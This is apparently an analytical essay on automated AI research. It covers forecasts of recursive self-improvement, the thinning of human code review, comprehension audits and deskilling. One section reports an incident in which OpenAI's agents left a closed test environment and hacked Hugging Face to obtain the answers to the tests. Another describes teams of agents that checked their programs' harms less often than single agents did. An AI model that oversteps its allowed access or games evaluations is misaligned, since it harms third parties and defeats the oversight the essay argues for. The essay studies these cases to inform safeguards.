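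Cotra's argument starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both software and training compute. If each had supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a factor of two to three. She then assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally, so the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to software, which is four to nine times. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the figure to about ten.

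Anthropic's staff informally estimate that their internal models make them about 12 times more productive. But when Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. In July, METR's Kwa (2026) argued that the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

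Cotra presents the tenfold boost as a sign of how powerful the systems have become, but it also indicates strongly diminishing returns, because ten times the labour has only doubled progress. Her square rule implies a λ of one half in the equation, far below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use. With the number of experiments fixed, *r* would then exceed 1 only if β were below one half. Her argument therefore makes a large effect on researchers more believable without showing that the loop will accelerate by itself, though cheaper experiments could still make that happen.

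### Google DeepMind's contrary report

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while people remained involved.

On 29 November the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control part of the computing power the lab uses to develop future versions of Gemini.

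The two statements are compatible. Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely, for AI that helps researchers design and debug its successors, and did not claim that the loop runs without people. AI can do much of the work without speeding up overall progress if the remaining human tasks hold it back or the problems get harder just as quickly. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is better evidence about the pace of progress because it came from a formal assessment, while the interview gave no measure of acceleration. But the finding covers events only up to the first of the four models.

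Google is assessing itself, as Anthropic was in August, and a developer may have reason to understate an acceleration that would call for stricter safeguards. If the findings about both companies are right, automation has helped one frontier developer much more than another, which would fit METR's lower estimate for the whole industry.

### Forecasts of an explosion

Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz reports a less dramatic extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude carries out. In Todd's extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and expect that by mid-2028 AI will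 handle research projects that take months. In May, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%.

Most of these forecasts cover automation but not what follows it. If full automation arrived at the end of 2027 and Chan and colleagues' projection then held, progress would be ten times faster by about May 2029. With an *r* of 1.2, it would reach that speed in mid-2030, and with an *r* below 1 it never would. The date of automation is therefore of little use in predicting an explosion without a better estimate of *r*.

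Recent forecasting errors have been underestimates. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These errors are a reason to take seriously forecasts that AI will automate research soon, but they are not much evidence about *r*, because someone who expects automation too late can still be right that the returns diminish afterwards.

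### Measurements that would settle it

Asking researchers how much AI helps them will not settle whether automated AI research speeds itself up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such questions poorly. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in its estimate because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

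A company could learn more by withholding its newest model from a random half of its research teams for two months, then measuring how much each team's discoveries reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. Comparing the two halves would show what the model adds without relying on anyone's impression. To find out whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do, the company could test a set of ideas at several scales and check how well the small tests predicted the results of the large ones.

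The most direct test of *r* would track software efficiency while compute stayed fixed. After four doublings of efficiency, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as at the start if *r* were 1.2, but only 0.6 times as fast if *r* were 0.8. This threefold difference should be detectable even in noisy data. But the four doublings would take about 15 months in the first case and 22 in the second, and the test works cleanly only after AI has automated all the research. If there were an explosion, anyone who waited for the result before deciding on a limit would be deciding while it was already under way.

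Governments would therefore have to estimate *r* beforehand from companies' data. The most important data would be the split of research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers, which Chan and colleagues want reported. The monthly reports under California's SB 27 would not show this split if they used only the compute categories described so far, because experiments and AI researchers would both count as research and development. Splitting that category in two could fix this.

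## Can people still understand and direct the work?

People can lose track of automated research long before it speeds itself up. To correct a mistake, somebody has to notice it, understand it, and have the time and authority to act. Agents produce work faster than anyone can read it, so reviewers begin to approve changes they have not understood. A company can use other AI systems to review the work, but these may miss the same faults as the system that produced it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of work could overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work too difficult for experts to follow.

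### More code for each reviewer

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from about 21 to 44. The paper attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, but its data cannot show how much of the rest came from AI.

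Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human reviewer grew more than these percentages did, because total volume tripled. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, 11 had no human reviewer. It later handled 310 in the same amount of time, and about 99 of those had none, nine times as many.

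Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. A revert happens only if a change has a fault, somebody notices it, and that person undoes the change instead of patching it:

revert rate = fault rate × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults undone

A steady revert rate is good evidence against a large increase in obvious failures, which is how He and colleagues read it. It cannot exclude a slow build-up of faults that nobody has found, or of code that works but is hard to change. Suppose 4% of changes have a serious fault, developers notice half of those faults, and they undo half of the faulty changes they notice. The revert rate is 1%. If the fault rate doubles to 8%, but less thorough review means that developers notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%.

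*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counted later repairs instead of reverts. It followed 6,774 accepted changes by agents and compared them with human changes in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. At the time of acceptance, the changes that would need fixing looked almost the same as the others, so reviewers could not have saved time by reading only the suspicious ones. The agent that made the change also supplied about 70% of the fixes. This saves labour, but an agent can then introduce and repair a fault without anyone on the team learning what went wrong.

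### What a reviewer notices that tests miss

Thinner human review would matter less if automatic tests caught the same problems. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. Most of these changes had passed SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark that runs a project's tests on a proposed fix. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each change, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones.

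METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for the maintainers' strictness. Some changes had poor style, others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the original problem. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so today's failure rate could be much lower. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, which is a reason not to idealise human review.

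Tests are even weaker evidence when the agent that made the change also wrote the tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 that the researchers measured, nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them could not show that the change had worked.

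### When copies of a model check each other

An AI reviewer helps most when its mistakes differ from the author's. Suppose the author and the reviewer each overlook a share *m* of the faults, and the correlation between their oversights is ρ. Then

share that both overlook = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If an AI author and an AI reviewer each overlook 20% of faults and their oversights are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If their oversights have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. If the reviewer is a copy of the author and overlooks exactly the same faults, 20% do, and ten more copies would not lower that figure. A person who overlooks 40% of faults, but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 8%. Human review can therefore be worth keeping even after AI becomes the better reviewer.

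Adding agents can also reduce the amount of checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single Claude agents and to teams of nine copies, one managing and eight writing code. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while catching at least 95% of cases and costing no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The finished programs therefore showed how their builders had weighed missed cases against money.

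Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two Opus models and 5 points or less for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Developers therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests on another task.

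Srinivasan and colleagues favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, an effect psychologists first studied in human bystanders. The teams ran the finished program less often, found harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they found. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Agents mostly kept to their assigned parts. Developers usually want this, because an agent that rewrites whatever it finds can also do damage.

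Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the system's safety requirements first. This brought the sepsis teams back to roughly the level of a single agent. A safety lead that is another copy of the same model ensures that someone looks for problems, but it does not help with faults that every copy overlooks. The experiments used only Claude models, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

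### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to hacking tests that they were supposed to complete in a closed environment. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that the field had run such tests for years, but that the models had become capable enough for a failed test to reach real systems.

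According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen agents going online without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. The staff had an alarm and the authority to act on it, but they misjudged what the activity meant, and another alarm would not have fixed that.

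OpenAI paused some training and delayed the release of its Astra model. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI found that its training may have accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour.

Supporters of binding rules cite the OpenAI hacking incident as proof that the danger is real. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for AI developers, calling it "clear evidence" that society does not know how to build more powerful agents in a fully safe way. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, said that most existing regulation does not cover AI companies' internal use of their models.

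Opponents of limits treat the break-in as an accident to learn from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some failures are inevitable in complex systems. It compares the break-in to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first computer emergency response team. On this view, governments should build the capacity to respond instead of banning categories of experiment. But the essay acknowledges that Perrow wanted society to consider abandoning some technologies, and that the response network took until 2005 to build. It adds that nobody has two decades this time. That is a reason to slow the agents down while the capacity to respond is built.

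People who want to keep alternatives can point to how Hugging Face responded to the attack. It first tried to analyse the attack with hosted AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, and adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

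Some critics distrust OpenAI's account. Lawfare notes that the company did not describe the failure as negligence or a badly configured test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues both that OpenAI was responsible, because it left its agents unattended for days, and that developers do not fully control such models. If negligence were the whole explanation, a careful company could continue without limits, but the incidents at Anthropic and Meta make that hard to believe.

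### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues want outsiders to test whether the staff of AI companies still understand their own research. They studied how often human reviewers commented on changes to public AI projects from 224 organisations. By mid-2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Frontier developers may differ from public projects, but Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admitted to barely looking at raw code any more.

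Their proposed comprehension audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis:

1. Auditors with long-term access to the company, such as embedded evaluators, choose a piece of research. It might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as agent output that people seem hardly to have opened.
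2. They study the code, records and results before they tell the people responsible.
3. They summon the people who directed the work and accepted its results, at notice too short for cramming.
4. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results showed. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer.
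5. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass with gaps to close by a deadline, or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force meanwhile.

For each important question about the design, the code's behaviour or how the team reached its decisions, at least one person must have a thorough answer, but no one has to know everything. For findings and their analysis, good familiarity is enough. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

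A team fails if it has one critical gap or gives a pattern of weak answers about an important part. The team must then stop developing that piece of work, and the company may not release or internally use any system that depends on it until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, so they have less reason to bluff.

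If a share *f* of a company's research would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Seventeen random audits every three months have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if 25% of the research would fail an audit, but only a 58% chance if 5% would. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single badly understood change that causes damage. To find such a change, auditors would have to rely on warning signs.

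Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. Few outsiders have the expertise to run one, and most of those who do depend on the companies for access. The audit has to exempt a model's inner workings because nobody fully understands them, so a team could explain every decision it made and still have trained a model with harmful aims. Passing the audit shows that the team could notice many kinds of mistake, which is necessary for oversight but does not make the model safe.

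### Checking without understanding

Some work needs much less human understanding than these audits do. As with the Yang–Mills proof, people who rely on a proof in Lean have to understand the statement but not the steps. They also have to trust the small program that checks the steps, but it applies the same fixed rules to every proof.

Computer-checked proofs also work for software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published one showing that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years of work, far too much for most software. If AI greatly reduces that labour, people could have better reasons to trust some programs than they ever had from reading the code.

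A hospital could require a proof that its dispensing software never orders more than the prescribed dose. A pharmacist could judge that requirement without reading code. The proof would not help if a doctor typed the wrong dose or a pump malfunctioned, and it would not cover dangers nobody had thought to write down. People would still need to understand what the software must do, even if they no longer understood how it worked.

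Choosing a research direction is different because there is no agreed statement to verify. A company sees only the results of the direction it chose, often months later. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can already predict better than people, in some situations, which research ideas will succeed. A company can check the accuracy of such predictions, but an excellent record of predicting which ideas will raise a model's test scores doesn't show that higher scores are worth pursuing. A system could also be right about many small choices and still be wrong, by accident or design, about the one that determines how the next model learns.

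| Work | What can check it | What people must still understand |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | A small program that verifies every step | The statement |
| A faster version of a program | Timing, and the same outputs for the same inputs | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| An experiment on a model's safety | Another team repeating it | Whether it measures the danger |
| A research direction | Little, until the results arrive | The goal, and why this path should lead there |

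The decisions that matter most for recursive self-improvement are what the next model should be like and whether to believe the evidence that it is trustworthy. These decisions are among the hardest parts of the work to check. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in the research may lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems.

### How much lost understanding would justify a limit

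People need to be able to find and correct a serious mistake without depending on the system that made it. A rule that somebody must understand everything would forbid ordinary engineering, because nobody has ever understood the whole of a large program. At the company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers were already approving about half of all changes without comment before the target.

People can often still understand and direct the work, even when no one has read it. Lost understanding is not a reason to restrict the AI system if a proof or a thorough independent test covers the harm that matters and people can reverse any other mistake.

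A limit on use makes sense when people are approving work that could do serious harm and that they can neither explain nor independently check. In that case, a hospital should accept changes to its dispensing software only as fast as its engineers and pharmacists can examine them. A developer should not use a new training method until someone on the team can explain what it does. Neither limit has to last long, because each can end once someone understands the work.

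A limit on building is justified only after a greater loss of understanding, when a developer can no longer judge its next model without relying on that model or its close relatives. Restricting release would not be enough then, because a hidden fault could pass into the successor and into the tools people would use to look for it. Three signs would be strong evidence of this loss: repeated audit failures in the teams responsible for training or safeguards, reviewers and monitors that regularly miss faults planted by other staff, and serious warnings that staff see but cannot interpret. The developer should then stop training more capable models until it can pass the audits, catch the planted faults, and interpret the warnings.

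The evidence so far supports limits on use for high-stakes software, where human review is declining and tests alone miss too much. It does not show that every frontier developer has lost the ability to judge its next model. OpenAI showed the third sign in June, and the two-week pause in training that followed was the right kind of limit, though OpenAI chose both its length and the conditions for ending it. Whether other developers should stop depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. If developers bear it, a company would have to halt training until it passed an audit and a planted-fault test, whereas if the regulator bears it, a company could keep training until it failed one. Both approaches require the tests to exist, and a developer could start running them now without slowing its research much.

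## Does reliance destroy the ability to do without?

Keeping alternatives to AI helps only if they still work after years of relying on it. A hospital's standby engineers, for example, are useful only while they can still repair the software. Alternatives can fail in four ways. Experienced people can lose a skill they no longer use. Beginners may never gain it, because AI does the work they would have learned on. An organisation can build so much around one supplier that leaving becomes slow and expensive. Institutions can come to need people so little that people lose the power to refuse.

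### Programmers who learn with AI help

Programmers learn partly by getting stuck and working out why, and they get stuck less often when an AI assistant supplies working code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured the effect on learning in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They paid 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

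The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults, a skill that anyone reviewing AI-written code needs. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors taught people much of what the quiz tested.

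Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

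The Next Web's *Never-skilling* cites the experiment as evidence that novices who rely on AI may never become good. It distinguishes this from deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse. The experiment is weak evidence about whole careers because it took about an hour, the quiz followed immediately, and nobody needed Trio for a job. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although The Next Web describes them as mostly junior. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, but they expect them to do more harm than the chatbot in their experiment because using an agent takes even less thought.

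Other controlled studies disagree about the average effect. In 2023 Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom had an AI code generator. A week later, working without it, those who had used it did no worse than the others. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares further experiments, not all of them on programming. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. In trials with 1,222 people, it lowered them by about 0.42, enough to move an average student to about the 34th. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better afterwards than those who asked for finished work.

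### Doctors who went back to working unaided

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system but still did some examinations without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 unaided colonoscopies, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

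That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined. But the study was not randomised, and differences in the patients or the time of year may explain part of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

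| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group, but they could not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the fall could plausibly have been as large as from 28% to about 23%. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

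The two results are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked unaided, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that plans to phase out an AI system over several months, but one that loses its system overnight would be closer to the Polish case.

Pilots have relied on automation for longer than software engineers have relied on AI. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched the automation off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising that an instrument had failed. If software engineers are similar, those kept on standby to take over from AI will lose the ability to diagnose faults in code before they forget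 how to write it.

### Fewer places to learn

Even if today's experts keep their skills, somebody has to replace them when they retire. Beginners usually learn by doing the simpler parts of an expert's work, which are often the parts a machine takes over first. Matt Beane found this in a 2019 study of surgical training in American hospitals. Surgeons need a trainee's hands in a conventional operation but can do nearly everything alone with a robot. Most trainees therefore watched, and many qualified with little practice.

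Early signs of a similar change have appeared in office work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% below a year earlier.

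Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and overall employment held up. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, not to help with tasks they still do themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Part of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data. But it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

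Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), it found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures from jobs:

| Canadian jobs | Hiring rate, six months before November 2022 | Hiring rate, six months before August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low exposure to AI, workers aged 15–29 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
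| More open to replacement by AI, workers aged 15–29 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Youth hiring fell more in jobs where AI matters less, which is the opposite of what a strong AI effect would produce. Hiring for coding jobs fell steeply, but the hiring rate had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, and firms may have been correcting for that. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, also pointed to American tariffs and changes in immigration.

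The two studies measure different things. Statistics Canada's age group includes 15-year-olds with weekend jobs, which could hide a change among new graduates. The Bank of Canada did find signs that job seekers have a harder time entering the occupations most exposed to AI than they did in 2019, though it calls these results "only signals". There is good evidence that fewer young Americans are entering exposed occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the reason. The supply of future experts depends more on how many people are in training than on why that number has changed.

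A shortage of experts would take a long time to appear. Suppose a career lasts 40 years, it takes the first ten to become an expert, and employers permanently cut their intake of beginners by 19%. The number of experts would not change for ten years. It would be down by about 6% after 20 years and by the full 19% only after 40. If AI systems could do the experts' work by then, employers might not notice the shortage. Otherwise, an employer who noticed it would still need ten years to train a replacement.

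### Leaving a supplier

Most interruptions to AI services so far have been short. On 10 September 2025 an outage at Anthropic briefly cut programmers off from its models. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many people for about three hours. Such outages interrupt work, but they are too short to show whether anyone has lost the ability to work without AI.

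A supplier can also decide to stop selling. In June 2025 the maker of Windsurf, a coding tool, said that Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Windsurf kept operating by promoting Google's Gemini and getting some Claude capacity through other companies. Like the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, the cutoff was only a nuisance because good substitutes existed.

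Switching AI models is harder once a customer has fitted its instructions, tests and other software to one of them. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, the chairs warned that removing these models later would take years. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure now.

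The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so they had a reason to make removal sound difficult. Customers can also download these models, which is unusual, and a Chinese supplier cannot switch off a copy that runs on an American company's own computers. A well-organised company might replace a model in weeks, but many companies would first have to find out which of their own and their suppliers' products contain it. The removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks makes the warning more believable. Congress set up a programme to pay for that removal in March 2020 and approved the last of the money only in December 2024. Software is easier to replace than radio masts, so the comparison probably gives an upper limit on how hard it would be to remove the models.

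### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a larger form of dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI system did what its owner wanted:

1. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, soldiers, taxpayers, customers and audiences.
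2. As AI systems come to do this work better or more cheaply, competition pushes each organisation to use them in place of people.
3. People then lose the influence they had through being needed. They may keep the vote and the right to strike, but a strike changes nothing if the work goes on without them.
4. The weakened institutions cannot repair one another. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens when they ask it to regulate those companies.

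Statisticians at the hospital who object to an unsafe trial can now refuse to analyse it. Once the software does the analysis and nobody else knows how to, they can still object, but they will have no work to withhold. They can lose this power without anyone deciding to take it away.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted instead that people would spend a growing share of their work controlling AI systems by specifying tasks, monitoring the results and deciding what to permit. If organisations still need that work, people keep their bargaining power. For Kulveit and colleagues to be right, AI would have to take over the supervision as well. People still direct the research at frontier developers, but OpenAI researchers' willingness to give up colleagues in exchange for agents suggests how quickly people can become dispensable.

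Another objection is that people can have influence without being needed as workers. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. The defenders answer that pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and under governments that still need those relatives to work. Nobody knows how secure property and votes would be if almost everyone did as little paid work as pensioners do.

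Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest historical test, since their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. This evidence suggests that disempowerment is not inevitable and that rights are safer if people establish them before their labour loses its value. But even an oil state needs human soldiers, officials and doctors, so it is a milder case than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear.

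### Skills that societies gave up safely

Few people today can shoe a horse, use a slide rule or find their position from the stars, and hardly anyone is worse off. People who see little reason to worry about dependence can fairly say that every useful tool makes some skill rare, and that people use the time they save to learn other things. They would have little time for this if society insisted on keeping every old skill.

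Many of these skills were safe to lose because the replacement was dependable and a few people kept the old knowledge. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars, after satellite positioning made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Textbooks and some teachers still existed, so the gap did little damage.

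Knowledge that nobody writes down is harder to recover. When the United States wanted to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it needed a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency spent years working out how to make Fogbank again.

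The comparison with horseshoes and slide rules also fails when people need the lost skill to judge what replaced it. A shopkeeper who can't do long division can still trust a calculator, because it applies fixed rules that others have checked thoroughly. An AI system that does engineering work makes varied and sometimes subtle mistakes, and an engineer who cannot diagnose faults cannot tell its good repairs from its bad ones. A calculator's maker also gains no influence over how the shop is run, whereas a hospital that relied on one AI system for its research, code and administrative decisions would have few people left who could question any of them or teach others how.

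A hospital can let its programmers forget how to write routine code, as long as some of them can still diagnose a failure, read the design and test a replacement.

### Which remedies work

Practice without AI has the best evidence behind it, though most of that evidence comes from other skills. In a randomised trial published in 2019, Anderson and colleagues had hospital staff practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation at different intervals for a year. By the end, 58% of those who practised monthly performed it excellently, against 26% of those who practised every three months and 15% of those who practised once a year. Skill at diagnosing software may fade at a different rate, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single annual exercise. Practice should also concentrate on the hard parts, such as finding a planted fault, since Casner's pilots had most trouble with those.

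People may use AI in practice sessions meant to be done without it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. An employer would need to supervise the sessions or hold them on computers with no access to an AI assistant.

Changing the kind of help AI gives beginners may work better than forbidding it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave hints instead of answers, or with no chatbot. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this harm. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the usage patterns among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

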